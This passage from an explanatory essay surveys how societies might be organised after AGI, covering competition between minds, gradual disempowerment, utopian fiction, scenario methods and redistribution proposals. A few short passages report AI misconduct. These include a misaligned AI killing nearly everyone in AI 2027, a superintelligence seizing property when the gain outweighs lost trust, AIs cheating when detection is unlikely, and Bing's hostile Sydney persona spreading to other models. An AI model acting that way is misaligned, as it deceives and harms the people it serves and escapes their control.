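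Hanson avoids this problem mostly by assuming that brains are too complex to reorganise, and he discusses merging minds only briefly, as a variation on his main scenario. That assumption does little to rule out the problem for other kinds of AI, since developers can already combine some models by merging their parameters.

### Outcompeting what people value

Nick Bostrom considered where such competition might lead in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one scenario, minds running on computers hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, as a company might hire outside accountants. The economy thrives, but eventually nobody in it is conscious. In another, minds give up every activity that doesn't help them compete. People may have evolved to enjoy music, humour and dancing partly because these show off health and intelligence. If minds could prove their abilities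 in ways that took less effort, a mind that went on dancing would be at a disadvantage.

Bostrom's remedy is to change which minds prosper, for example by taxing those that have given up what people value. One country can't do this alone, because untaxed rivals elsewhere would outgrow it. He concludes that the remedy may require a singleton, which could be a world democracy, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a set of rules effectively enforced everywhere. In the growth example, a tax that cut the faster group's growth from 6% to 5% would keep its share of all resources at 1% permanently. But if nobody imposed the tax for 485 years, the group would own half of all resources and might refuse to pay.

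In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* (Carlsmith, 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished whether people can compete from whether their values can. When parents hire a security guard, the guard does the work but the parents' care for their children directs it. AIs might similarly do all the work while human values direct them. Human labour could then be worthless without human values losing any influence.

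Those values could still lose in two ways. One is an arms race, where a reliable agreement would help both sides because both would prefer to spend less on weapons. The other is competition with what Carlsmith calls locusts, agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Locusts might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. They have no reason to agree to a slower race, because they want to burn those resources.

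Against other rivals, people with good values might rely on what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls strategy-stealing. Someone who wants happy people and someone who wants paperclips both need resources to get them. The one who wants happy people can copy everything the other does to gain resources, then spend them on people. But locusts never stop reinvesting to spend what they gain. Suppose everyone earns a 10% return, and a decent society spends a fifth of its income on things it values, so it grows at 8%. Locusts that start with 1% of resources and reinvest everything would catch up in about 250 years. The society could keep its lead by reinvesting everything too, but it would have to keep putting off what it wanted the resources for.

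Carlsmith lists other possible handicaps for people with good values. They may refuse to lie, have to protect fragile human bodies, and devote many resources to making sure their successors share their values. They may also stop to think about whether a strategy is wrong while less careful rivals go ahead. He concludes that the best futures probably require limits on competition, such as a ban on creating locusts, but finds this frightening because the power needed to enforce such limits everywhere could produce tyranny or stagnation.

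How much of this control people would need depends partly on whether defenders or attackers have the advantage in space. If the first settlers of a galaxy could hold it against anyone, groups that later grew faster could not push them out. One reader, replying to Carlsmith, thought defenders would probably have the advantage and estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's expected value.

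Carlsmith also doubts that a world of locusts would be completely worthless. The locusts would have to be very intelligent to build spaceships and defeat rivals, and perhaps any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious. He is less optimistic about kindness, because cooperating with equals doesn't require being nice to the weak.

### Institutions that stop needing people

People could lose influence even if nobody builds a locust and every AI follows instructions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Duvenaud and four colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because they need people to keep running. Kulveit and his colleagues think the second reason may matter more but is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

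Payments for labour make up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so businesses mostly pay people to make things for other people. If AIs did the work, people would have less to spend unless someone redistributed the income, and businesses would turn to other customers. Firms and individuals might also stop investing in human skills before machines could fully replace them, which would speed up the replacement.

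**Culture.** Harmful ideas can spread, but an idea that destroyed the communities that held it would usually disappear with them. That limit would no longer apply if AIs could create ideas and pass them to one another. A small example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Posts and news stories about Sydney became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

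Governments would no longer need people as taxpayers, soldiers or officials. If AIs also wrote and interpreted the laws, the legal system could become too complex for people to use without an AI's help.

Fixing one of these systems can weaken another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy things again, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs them. Duvenaud expects many citizens to become full-time activists, since political pressure would be their only way to increase their income. Governments would then have a reason to weaken their citizens' influence, and those that left it intact might be at a disadvantage against other states.

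Kulveit and his colleagues, like Millidge, think people could lose influence while getting richer. They compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more productive than ever but have little influence over the countries around them. In a worse outcome, AIs would outbid humans for land and energy until many people could not afford necessities.

The argument probably exaggerates how well people's usefulness has protected them. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." But sugar planters in the Caribbean needed enslaved workers and still worked many of them to death, because they could buy replacements. Being needed protects people only if they are hard to replace or can refuse to work. This doesn't make the future look any better, since people after AGI would be easy to replace as well as unnecessary.

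Duvenaud's biggest reason for hope is that people would have their own AIs, which could warn them about all this and help them act together, but he doubts that would be enough. People have seen wars coming and still failed to prevent them, and a government might keep the most helpful AIs for itself and allow citizens only versions that refuse to organise opposition. Much also depends on how widely rules apply. A hospital that insists on human surgeons may lose patients to its competitors, but a national law could require them in every hospital, so that competitive pressure would have to come from abroad.

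### When one power controls expansion

Selection is of little use for predicting a world in which one power, or an early agreement, controls who may expand. Under such a singleton, minds that copy themselves quickly will spread only if the rules allow it. The forecaster then has to work out what those rules are and whether they are locked in, and can't infer either from growth rates.

Competition might produce such a power. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) argues that rivalry between states makes war increasingly destructive, and that this and the struggle of individuals and groups for recognition together lead to a single world state. "Inevitable" is a very strong word, since no world state has ever existed. But Millidge also thinks that competition between AIs could end in a singleton, which would probably last. If they are right, selection arguments may work well for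 a while and then stop working.

Even a singleton would find it hard to keep control across interstellar distances. Signals take several minutes to cross a Dyson sphere, so a mind that size might have one thought every few minutes. It could not think as one mind with a colony light-years away, and would have to send successors that made their own decisions. If their aims drifted, competition could start again. Millidge compares this to cancer, in which cells start reproducing for themselves instead of serving the body. A singleton that could not trust its successors might choose not to expand.

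Selection doesn't always produce a single winner either. Carlsmith points out that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land, so there may be no overall ranking of competitors. Millidge gives the example of plankton, which remain very diverse even though they compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. One reason is that when a species becomes common, others evolve to counter it. To add this effect to the growth example, suppose the faster group's growth rate starts near 6% but falls by 0.02 percentage points for every percentage point of the world it owns. Once it owns half the world, it grows at 5%, like everyone else, and its share stops rising.

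### When competition produces familiar values

Bostrom worries that competition will destroy human values, but Millidge argues that competition created them. Our ancestors evolved under severe scarcity, and groups that cooperated beat individuals who didn't. Affection helped people cooperate, while anger made them punish cheats. Even envy was useful, because it discouraged anyone from becoming too powerful. Many other animals have similar drives, so Millidge thinks competing AIs might develop them too, but only under certain conditions.

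| Condition | Would it hold among AIs? |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Not if one became stronger than all the others together |
| Both sides can gain from cooperating | Less often, if each AI cared about only one thing |
| Cheating is possible | Perhaps not, if AIs could read one another's thoughts |
| Repeated dealings, memory and communication | Probably better than among people |
| Limited computing power | Perhaps not, if AIs could work out exactly when cheating pays |

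If cheating were impossible, AIs would cooperate without needing honesty as a value, which might be a good outcome. The last condition is more worrying. Suppose a thief gains 10 if nobody notices and loses 100 if somebody does. With a 20% chance of getting caught, the thief loses 12 on average, so "never steal" is a good rule for anyone who can't tell safer opportunities from riskier ones. An AI that could pick out the opportunities with only a 2% chance of getting caught would gain 7.8 on average from each, so it would do better without the rule.

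The first condition may be the hardest for humans to meet. A strong AI would have to treat weaker AIs reasonably well as long as they could unite against it, but people might add nothing to such an alliance. Millidge suggests building as many AIs with good values as possible, so that they can unite against the few that lack such values. He also suggests connecting human brains to computers so that people can contribute to the alliance, but admits he has no good answers.

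Less competition might not protect human values either. Millidge thinks that when selection is weak, values mostly drift, usually for the worse. According to Duvenaud, Hanson has a similar worry about present-day culture, because he thinks wealth and global contact have weakened the selection that used to eliminate harmful customs.

Millidge's most encouraging evidence is that liberal societies, which let people with different beliefs work together, outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. He wonders whether some equivalent could attract many different kinds of mind. Carlsmith is more cautious because he thinks a century or so of evidence covers only a small fraction of possible political strategies, and some untried ones may be both more competitive and much worse to live under.

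## Utopias, fiction and scenario exercises as methods

Selection arguments can help predict which of several ways of living would spread, but someone has to think of those ways first. Utopian writers, novelists and people who run scenario exercises try to do this. The best-known objection to their work comes from Karl Marx. A reviewer had complained that he only analysed existing facts, and in 1873 Marx answered that he did not write recipes for the cook-shops of the future. He expected people to work out the institutions of a new society while they were creating it, in conditions nobody could describe beforehand.

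In *Utopia and the socialist imagination*, McManus (2026) notes that Marx often broke his own rule. In 1875, for example, he sketched a society in which workers receive certificates for the hours they have worked and exchange them for goods that took as long to make.

Marx's objection also assumes that people will have time to work things out later, which they will not if AGI leads to lock-in. Developers have to give their machines instructions from the start. If nobody has thought about alternatives by then, those instructions will probably entrench today's arrangements or the preferences of a few developers.

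### Utopias as questions

The sociologist Ruth Levitas agrees that blueprints are a bad idea. In *Utopia as Method* (2013), she treats a utopia as a provisional proposal for people to discuss, criticise and revise. Her method has three modes, which we can apply to a proposal to pay everyone a basic income after AGI:

1. Archaeology digs out the picture of a good society behind a proposal. Here it might be one in which people are mainly consumers and a state supports them.
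2. Ontology asks what people would be like in that society and what they would need in order to flourish. They might be well fed but feel useless.
3. Architecture designs institutions to suit the answer. For example, each town might get its own machines and decide together what to make with them.

*A Topian Artistic Methodology* quotes Levitas as calling the three modes "indivisible". A designer who skipped the second mode could easily build a system that feeds people but makes them miserable. Archaeology resembles Jan Kulveit's search for hidden assumptions in economic forecasts, but Levitas looks for hidden ideals. None of the three modes shows whether the towns would keep their machines if a stronger neighbour wanted them.

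Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), which gave the genre its name, criticised the society of its day by describing an imaginary one. McManus retells a scene in which a lawyer defends England's harsh punishments for theft, and a traveller replies that England drives people to steal by keeping them poor, then punishes them for stealing. David Albertson and Jason Blakely, whose book McManus reviews, point out that execution for theft and the divine right of kings both seemed self-evident in More's London and have since vanished. Private property, which More's Utopians also did without, still exists.

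In *Archaeologies of the Future* (2005), Fredric Jameson valued utopias because they fail, and thought the best ones failed most thoroughly. A writer trying to describe a completely different society always brings in something familiar or leaves a gap, and these failures show the limits of the writer's imagination. Edward Bellamy, for example, got rid of money but organised work like a nineteenth-century army.

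His idea suggests an experiment. Researchers could ask a hundred people to describe a society without firms, and count how many bring in something that hires, manages and dismisses workers under another name. If nearly all of them do, people may be unable to imagine life without firms, or large projects may need something like a firm. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so a failure of imagination can help us identify institutions that might be necessary, but it can't prove that they are.

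### Three invented societies

An economic model starts with a list of participants and what they want. A novelist has to describe how people live from day to day, and so has to decide things that a model can leave out, such as who brings up the children and what happens to people who break promises. A novelist can also invent the kind of radically new concept that, Alasdair MacIntyre argues, forecasters cannot predict.

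Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) follows one family through a singularity. Machines take apart the inner planets to build computers, and the minds running on them trade through a system called Economics 2.0. This system uses detailed models of what each participant wants and experiences, whereas money reduces each side's wishes to a single number, the price. Humans can't take part unless they alter their minds so much that they are hardly human any more. Companies have become living things, and one of the aliens is a company.

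Stross's Economics 2.0 makes it easier to discuss whether minds able to read one another would need prices less. But he doesn't explain it in enough detail for anyone to calculate who would get what. He mostly describes it through people who have fled from it, much as other authors avoid depicting superhuman minds directly.

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels describe a civilisation in which machines called Minds, much more intelligent than people, run the ships and habitats, and people get what they want by asking. In a 1994 essay, *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks argued that states and corporations would struggle to control people who lived in space, because a ship or habitat that supplies its own needs can leave or refuse to obey. This is a causal argument, and it complements the point that states rule people by being able to find them. However, a habitat can make control easier, because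 whoever runs it controls everyone's air.

The Culture still has some positional goods. In *Look to Windward* (2000), so many people want to attend one concert that they trade all kinds of favours for tickets, and a character jokes that they have reinvented money. The larger difficulty is that people in the Culture would have nothing to bargain with if the Minds stopped being kind. The novels show what depending on the Minds would be like if it went well, but give little reason to expect that it would.

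In Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* (1974), anarchists have settled a dry moon, Anarres, where a computerised office suggests jobs and people can refuse them. The novel has no superintelligence or abundance. The physicist Shevek discovers that power has returned without laws or money. A senior colleague controls which papers get published and takes some of the credit for Shevek's work, and people fear their neighbours' disapproval as others might fear the police. A model could estimate whether enough people would volunteer to plant trees on Anarres. It would probably leave out the senior colleague's power, because he has no official authority and owns nothing.

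| Arrangement | *Accelerando* | The Culture | *The Dispossessed* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage labour | Gone for ordinary humans, who can't compete | Gone: people do what interests them | Gone: people volunteer for jobs |
| Private ownership of productive property | Kept, but companies can own themselves | Gone: Minds run production | Gone: people use things without owning them |
| Money and markets | Replaced by Economics 2.0 | Gone: people ask for what they want | Gone: shared stores and dining halls |
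| Firms | Kept, as living things | Gone: Minds and voluntary groups | Gone: self-governing groups of workers |
| Territorial states | Lose most of their power | Gone: ships and habitats run themselves | Gone: volunteers coordinate production |
| The separate human person | Weakened: people copy themselves and merge the copies | Mostly kept, though people can store backups | Kept, but without inheritance |

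Le Guin's novel is useful because it changes five arrangements without changing the technology much. If she is right about how power would return, greater abundance might not prevent it. But a novelist decides what every character does, so a society can work in a novel even if real people would cheat until it collapsed.

### A world that doesn't need anyone's effort

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom assumes that people have solved their practical and political problems, and asks what they would then have reason to do. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines do all the paid work and people fill their time with other activities, from deep redundancy, in which most of those activities lose their point too.

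Suppose a retired accountant runs to stay healthy, learns Italian to talk to her neighbours and spends Saturdays choosing furniture. In a world of deep redundancy, a pill would make her just as fit, a device could give her fluent Italian, and an AI would pick the furniture she would like best. If she did these things only for their results, she would have no reason to do them.

Bostrom offers five kinds of value that could remain. People could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences such as understanding something beautiful, and do activities they value in themselves. They could also adopt artificial purposes, such as getting a golf ball into a hole using only clubs. Finally, some purposes come from culture and relationships, so nobody else can fulfil them. If a woman promised her dying father that she would look after his roses herself, a robot gardener can't keep the promise for her.

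Economic models of full automation address how people without wages could afford to live, whereas Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* asks what would give their lives purpose. Bostrom imagines a world without wage labour but says much less about who would own the machines or how anyone would govern them, because he assumes a "solved world" where such problems have already been dealt with. The book is therefore a poor guide to which institutions will exist, but it provides a good test for proposed ones, since an institution that gives everyone an income may still leave them with nothing they feel they need to do.

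### Why utopias put people off

The most attractive utopias might help people agree on what future to aim for, but attractive descriptions are rare. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky says he tested several utopias, some from books and some his own, on several hundred people. None reached an average score of 4 out of 5.

Karnofsky thinks utopias tend to sound dull because they lack conflict, and homogeneous because it is hard to describe many different lives at once. They also tend to sound alien, because people value things about their present lives that they can't easily name. His example is *Walden Two*, a 1948 novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. People in its community work about four hours a day, eat well and have plenty of time for music and tennis. Each feature sounds like an improvement, but together they made Karnofsky imagine fake smiles and a vague pressure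 not to complain.

A writer can avoid specifying how people live and say only that everyone is free to choose. The philosopher Robert Nozick did this when he proposed a framework in which people move between communities or start new ones. But then readers can't picture the result and don't find it very compelling.

The description that scored best in the survey was of this abstract kind. In it, people can buy or sell anything, and everyone can afford whatever they want. A utopia centred on government did very badly, even though most respondents were on the political left. Respondents may have preferred a utopia with money and markets because they like those arrangements, but they may also have found them easier to imagine. They also read that everyone in the winning utopia felt happy and fulfilled, which would improve the score of almost any society.

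Karnofsky suspects that a description of today's world would have horrified most people a thousand years ago. If so, a low rating for a strange society is weak evidence that it would be bad to live in, and choosing among utopias by popularity will favour ones that resemble the present.

*Visualizing Utopia* proposes a remedy, which the LessWrong user icely describes in *icely's Shortform* as a range of utopias that starts with today's world plus a few limited changes and ends with radical ones. Readers can then get used to one change at a time. But this works best if every intermediate society is also attractive, which may not be true. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right both work well, but a gradual transition between them would be a disaster.

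In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, the philosopher Stephen Cave (2026) takes the turmoil of the twentieth century as a warning and recommends a "pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope". He argues that avoiding catastrophe is not enough, and that if AGI is going to transform society, we must decide which transformations we want. The essay explores how AGI could help create the conditions for human flourishing. People could agree on conditions such as health or security without agreeing on how to live, but a society described only by such conditions is harder to picture.

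Cave does not specify who "we" are. The essay appeared on the website of the DeepMind Institute, which researchers at Google and Google DeepMind started and which presents its essays as conversation starters rather than Google's official view. A company that builds AGI has much more influence than its readers over which transformations happen. Forethought complains that almost no one has described a positive vision of what comes after superintelligence, and warns that without one, markets and geopolitics will determine the outcome.

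### Two questions and four futures

Scenario methods produce several futures at once, which makes it harder to mistake any of them for a prediction. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Decide what all the futures have in common.
2. Choose two uncertain questions that would make a big difference.
3. Give each question two possible answers and combine them, which produces four futures.
4. Work out how each society would operate and what would go wrong in it.

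Peter Frase's essay *Four Futures* (2011) assumes that machines can do all the work. Its two questions are whether energy and materials are abundant or scarce, and whether people are equals or an elite rules the rest.

| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| **Abundance** | Communism: people take what they want and compete only for esteem | Rentism: people pay the owners of ideas for permission to make things |
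| **Scarcity** | Socialism: everyone gets an equal right to use resources | Exterminism: the rich protect themselves from people they no longer need, and may eventually kill them |

Rentism is the least familiar of the four. In this scenario, a machine like the replicator in *Star Trek* can make anything at almost no cost, but owners use patents and copyright to charge a fee each time someone uses it, even for a cup of tea. People need incomes to pay these fees, but automation has eliminated most of their jobs. Frase expects some work to remain for designers, advertisers, lawyers and guards, though machines could do much of that too. The owners as a group would benefit from a tax that gave their customers money to spend, but each would prefer the others to pay it.

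In Frase's socialism, everyone has a right to an income, which they spend on tradable permits to use energy and materials. The scenario shows that a society could have prices and a market without wages. It would need a government to decide how many permits to issue, and people would still argue about the number.

Frase calls the four futures ideal types, because real societies fall somewhere between the extremes. The method is useful for working out what follows from a combination of conditions, such as the shortage of customers under rentism, but not for estimating how likely that combination is.

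### Dator's four images

From the 1970s onwards, Jim Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, sorted the images of the future he found in politics, fiction and everyday conversation, and concluded that nearly all of them belonged to four types. In continued growth, today's economy keeps expanding. In collapse, society breaks down. In discipline, people accept strict limits to protect something they value, such as nature or a religion. In transformation, technology or a spiritual change makes life completely different.

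In one of his workshops, each group receives a description of one type of future and has to accept it as true. Its members discuss how they would earn a living there, who would be better off and how the future could have come about. The groups then compare their answers before discussing which future they would prefer. In 2006, more than 500 people in Hawaii visited rooms representing different versions of the islands in 2050, with actors playing some of the inhabitants.

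Given the finding that people usually alter the first familiar example they think of, it makes sense to make them spend time in futures they consider unlikely or unpleasant. But Dator's types are too broad for comparing societies after a singularity, since every such society might count as transformation. We can still use the types if we apply them to what happens after the singularity. L Rudolf L's rich and static society would then be continued growth, and Bostrom's singleton that restrains competition would be discipline. *Accelerando* would still be transformation, because its changes don't stop.

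### Combining all six arrangements

Morphological analysis can cover all six arrangements, which two questions with two answers each cannot. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed the method in the 1940s and used it to list possible types of jet engine. Here, each arrangement could have three possible states. Money and markets, for example, might be general, limited to a few scarce things, or absent. Three states for each of the six arrangements give 3⁶, or 729, combinations.

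Because 729 scenarios are too many to write, the next step is to remove those that contradict themselves. The six arrangements form 15 pairs, and each pair has nine possible combinations, so there are 135 combinations to judge. A judge might decide that most people can't live on wages if money is absent, which removes one scenario in nine, or 81 of the 729. If she also decides that people can't own productive property without a state, that rules out 81 scenarios too, but nine of them were already removed, so 576 remain.

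The second decision is much more doubtful than the first. Guive Assadi argues that property is largely a convention, so he might keep many combinations that this judge rejects. Such disagreements matter because each combination must pass 15 judgments to survive. If each of the 135 pairs had an independent 10% chance of being judged impossible, about 150 combinations would survive on average, compared with about 26 if the chance were 20%.

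Checking pairs of assumptions can also miss contradictions among three. For example, a government might try to let minds copy themselves freely, pay every mind the same fixed income and cap its total spending. Any two of these policies are compatible, but all three together are not.

The method's main benefit is producing combinations nobody would have thought of, such as general markets with no firms or governments. A forecaster then has to explain why that couldn't happen, instead of overlooking it. But someone still has to think of the three states, and Economics 2.0 would not be on the list unless a participant had read Stross or had the same idea.

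### What real exercises have produced

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, ran a worldbuilding contest with up to $100,000 in prizes. Teams had to describe a hopeful world in 2045 in which AGI had existed for at least five years. Each entry included a timeline with events for every year, two short stories about a day in somebody's life, answers to a set of questions, and a piece in another medium, such as a video or artwork. A team that invented a new way to share wealth had to say when it started and how it affected an ordinary person.

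The rules also required the United States, the European Union and China to have kept an uneasy balance of power, with no major war. The entries therefore can't show whether people would imagine a world without territorial states, and the rules excluded many of the ways AGI might end them. Requiring a hopeful world was reasonable for a contest meant to produce goals, but it means the entries are not evidence of how likely a good outcome is.

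*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, is meant as a forecast. The team wrote about one period, asked what would most plausibly happen next, and repeated this until they reached an ending. They then started again and wrote another. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs, and on comments from over 100 people. In one of the two published endings, AI companies keep racing and a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, an American company slows down, a small committee gains control of superintelligence, and people live well on a basic income.

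Most of the scenario describes how AGI arrives, and only a few pages cover society afterwards. The better ending changes territorial states by leading to a world government under American influence. But ordinary people still receive money from a state, and the text doesn't explain in much detail why the committee would keep paying them. Critics ask the same question about economic forecasts. The step-by-step method makes each event follow from the last, but an early error affects everything after it.

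Existential Hope, a programme of the Foresight Institute, published two scenarios for 2035. In the first, countries agree to limit AIs that act independently, and people mostly use powerful AI as a tool. In the second, many groups develop technology in a decentralised way and concentrate on defence, so that no one can dominate the rest. Both scenarios describe how people might avoid or postpone a singularity, rather than society after one. Many forecasters leave this possibility out.

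Researchers have also begun to simulate societies with AI agents in place of people. In Project Sid (2024), the company Altera put up to about a thousand agents in the video game *Minecraft*, where they took up different jobs, voted on tax rules and spread a parody religion. In 2025 Jinghua Piao and colleagues at Tsinghua University published AgentSociety, a simulation of more than 10,000 agents with homes, jobs and social lives. The agents spent more and scored lower on a measure of depression when the researchers gave them a basic income.

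This simulation could help test policies for people who live roughly as we do now. It is less useful for studying life after AGI, because the agents run on language models trained on human writing, and the researchers told them to behave like people. They also built in employers, taxes and money, so the simulation could not show how a society without them might develop. A better test would give the agents different goals and resources, let them copy themselves, and see whether they invented anything like property. Even then, agents trained on thousands of books about property might just imitate what those books describe.

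### Vivid stories and chosen questions

Added details can make a story feel more likely even as they make it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters at a conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47%. The second chance can't be higher, because any future with both events includes a suspension of relations.

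The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the break that they might not have thought of. Supplying such reasons makes scenarios useful, but it can also mislead by making an outcome seem more likely. Just imagining an outcome can have the same effect. In a study of the 1976 American election by the psychologist John Carroll, people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought he was more likely to win, while people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning tended to favor Ford's chances.

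Exercise organisers can reduce the problem by asking participants for probabilities before they read the stories, and by asking about the general outcome rather than a particular story. For example, the claim "People no longer live on wages in 2070" covers Frase's communism, the Culture and many futures nobody has described, so none of those can be more likely than the claim itself.

Probabilities don't help with questions that the organisers of a scenario exercise never ask. Frase asks whether people are equal and whether resources are scarce, but machines remain tools in all four of his futures. Kulveit would also ask whether machines remain tools, which doubles the number of futures to eight. In one new future, resources are abundant and AIs are in charge, which could resemble the Culture if the AIs are kind. In another, resources are scarce and AIs outbid people for land and energy, so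 people could all be treated as equals, as Frase hoped, and still be unable to afford food.

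## Arrangements proposed in place of today's

Other writers go beyond novels and scenario exercises to propose arrangements that people might actually adopt once machines can do most of the work. Wage labour shrinks under all of these proposals. The table shows how each would affect the other five arrangements, listed roughly from the smallest departure from today's society to the largest.

| Proposal | Changes | Keeps |
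|---|---|---|
| Basic income | None | All five |
| Shared ownership of capital | Who owns productive property, and sometimes whether they can sell or bequeath it | The other four |
| Bargaining by AI agents | Markets cover much more, and states do less | Private ownership, firms, the separate person |
| Limits on growth | The size of fortunes and the use of resources | All five, within the limits |
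| Planning by AI | Private ownership, firms and most markets | States, the separate person |
| Rewards chosen by AIs | What entitles people to an income | Markets and firms, at least among AIs |
| Communities with a right of exit | Territorial states | Whatever each community chooses |
| A division between humans and AIs | Human control of everything outside an agreed share | Whatever people choose inside it |
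| Rule by extrapolated preferences | Possibly all five | Whatever people would want on reflection |

### Sharing income or sharing ownership

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, leave aside how a government would raise money and compare ways of distributing it. They rank the schemes by how much control ordinary people would get over capital:

1. Philanthropy: rich owners give money away because other owners will cooperate only with those who do.
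2. Universal basic income: the state pays everyone cash.
3. A sovereign wealth fund: the state owns shares and pays out the dividends, as Alaska does. It can vote as a shareholder, and still gets its dividends if a company moves abroad.
4. Universal basic capital: people own shares themselves, with dividends and perhaps votes.
5. Basic capital with kill switches: each owner can also redirect, shut down or even destroy particular machines.

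Basic income and basic capital can give people the same income. Suppose Anna's capital earns £900,000 a year and Ben's earns £100,000. If the state taxes this income at 40% and shares the revenue equally, Anna ends up with £740,000 and Ben with £260,000. If it instead pools 40% of their capital and gives each of them half as a personal holding, each gets the same income as under the tax. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, find this equivalence in a model of full automation. They expect the tax to work less well in practice, because owners would have reasons to hide capital, move it abroad, and lobby for payments that grow more slowly than profits.

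A basic income also has to grow with the economy. If average income started at £60,000 and grew by 30% a year, a fixed payment of £12,000 would fall from 20% of the average to about 1.5% in ten years. It might still buy plenty of food, but not land or other positional goods. A holding of shares would grow without anyone voting for an increase. Growiec and colleagues warn that a tax on the use of AI models would eventually raise very little. Software can run on any suitable chip, so chips and robots become the bottleneck and their owners receive nearly all the income.

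But basic capital stops working if people can sell it. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them for very little. The economist John Roemer proposed a way to prevent this in 1994. Citizens would buy shares with coupons that they could not exchange for money, and when they died their shares would return to the state instead of passing to their heirs.

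In *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess eleven policies on agency and democratic power, welfare, feasibility, and durability across different scenarios. These aims can conflict. For example, a monthly payment can protect people's welfare without giving them any power over whoever pays it.

A Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, compares 24 policies and recommends starting with a negative income tax. In a simple version, the state guarantees everyone £12,000 and withdraws 50p for each pound of other income. Someone who earns £10,000 receives £7,000 from the state, and payments stop once income reaches £24,000. This costs much less than a basic income while most people have jobs. If wages disappeared, it would become a basic income for everyone who has little capital.

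Paying everyone in the world a basic income of $12,000 a year would cost about $98 trillion, which is most of what the world economy now produces. If output grew tenfold, the same payments would take less than a tenth of it. So the cost is mainly a problem during the transition, when people may already be losing their jobs but the economy has not yet grown much.

Critics worry more about power, because a government could stop paying people who have nothing they could withhold in response. In 2016 Alaska's governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend to residents. Trammell and Ho reply that rich countries already support many people whose work has little market value, and that no law of nature prevents this from continuing. They discuss kill switches mainly to show how far control could go.

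A kill switch would let owners go on strike by shutting down their machines. It could also deter theft. A superintelligence that is certain to win will seize property if its gain, *V*, exceeds the value of the trust it loses, *D*. If owners can destroy 80% of the property before it is seized, *V* falls from 2 to 0.4, for example, which may be less than *D*. However, a kill switch would not deter a thief who could rebuild the machines within weeks, and hackers or blackmailers could misuse it.

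AI companies have not settled on any of these schemes. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* mentions basic income, sovereign wealth funds and shared equity as possible responses to unprecedented unemployment, but expresses less certainty about what would be right in that case.

### Bargaining by everyone's agents

Redistribution gives people money to spend, but many things they care about, such as quiet streets, are not for sale. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, proposes in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that everyone should have an AI agent to bargain for them. The proposal starts from Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could make a private deal if bargaining took little time and money. At present, it takes too much of both for thousands of strangers to find one another, agree terms and enforce them, so governments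 make general rules instead.

Suppose your child has asthma and the driver of a diesel lorry plans to use your street. Your agent asks for a fee, and so do your neighbours' agents. The lorry's agent compares the total with the cost of a detour and chooses the cheaper option. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, everyone's agents drop their fees.

Bargaining is harder when everyone has a veto. Krier imagines a developer who needs the consent of every homeowner on a street. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines these into one offer. Krier says owners would have no reason to exaggerate, because everyone would receive the same price.

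But a common price can block a deal that would benefit everyone. Suppose three owners would accept £20,000, £30,000 and £100,000 for the harm a new building would do them, £150,000 in all, and the developer would pay up to £180,000. A common price has to be at least £100,000 to satisfy the third owner, which brings the total to £300,000. If each owner instead receives what they ask for, the first can ask for £50,000 and the deal still goes through, so owners no longer have an incentive to be honest.

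In 1990 the economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved that this problem can get worse as the number of people with a veto grows. It arises because people can hide what they want, so faster communication alone does not solve it. Krier also suggests a tax on the price each owner claims. At 2% a year, an owner who claims £100,000 pays £2,000. This discourages bluffing, but it also charges people who really are that attached to their homes. Agents that could prove what their users wanted would help more, if people were willing to reveal it.

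Wealth causes a deeper problem. A poor family might accept a factory's fumes because it needs the money, and the factory's owners can also afford a better agent. A reader of the Cosmos Institute essay objected that contracts for everything would therefore favour the rich. Krier would give everyone vouchers for an agent or a basic allowance of computing, and would use equal votes instead of payments for some community decisions. Someone must still decide whether people start with a right to clean air or a right to pollute, which determines who pays whom. Krier leaves that choice to existing law and democratic politics.

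Krier's plan keeps a smaller state to enforce contracts and prevent catastrophes such as engineered pandemics, but no higher authority can make that state keep its own promises. Krier answers that public records and automated audits would make abuses easier to see. However, exposing abuses does not stop a government that no longer needs its citizens from committing them.

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues expect an economy of AI agents to emerge by itself, with few barriers between it and the human economy. They warn that this could increase inequality and spread financial crises. They consider auctions as a fair way to allocate resources. If every agent started with the same budget, for example, rich people could not simply outbid everyone else.

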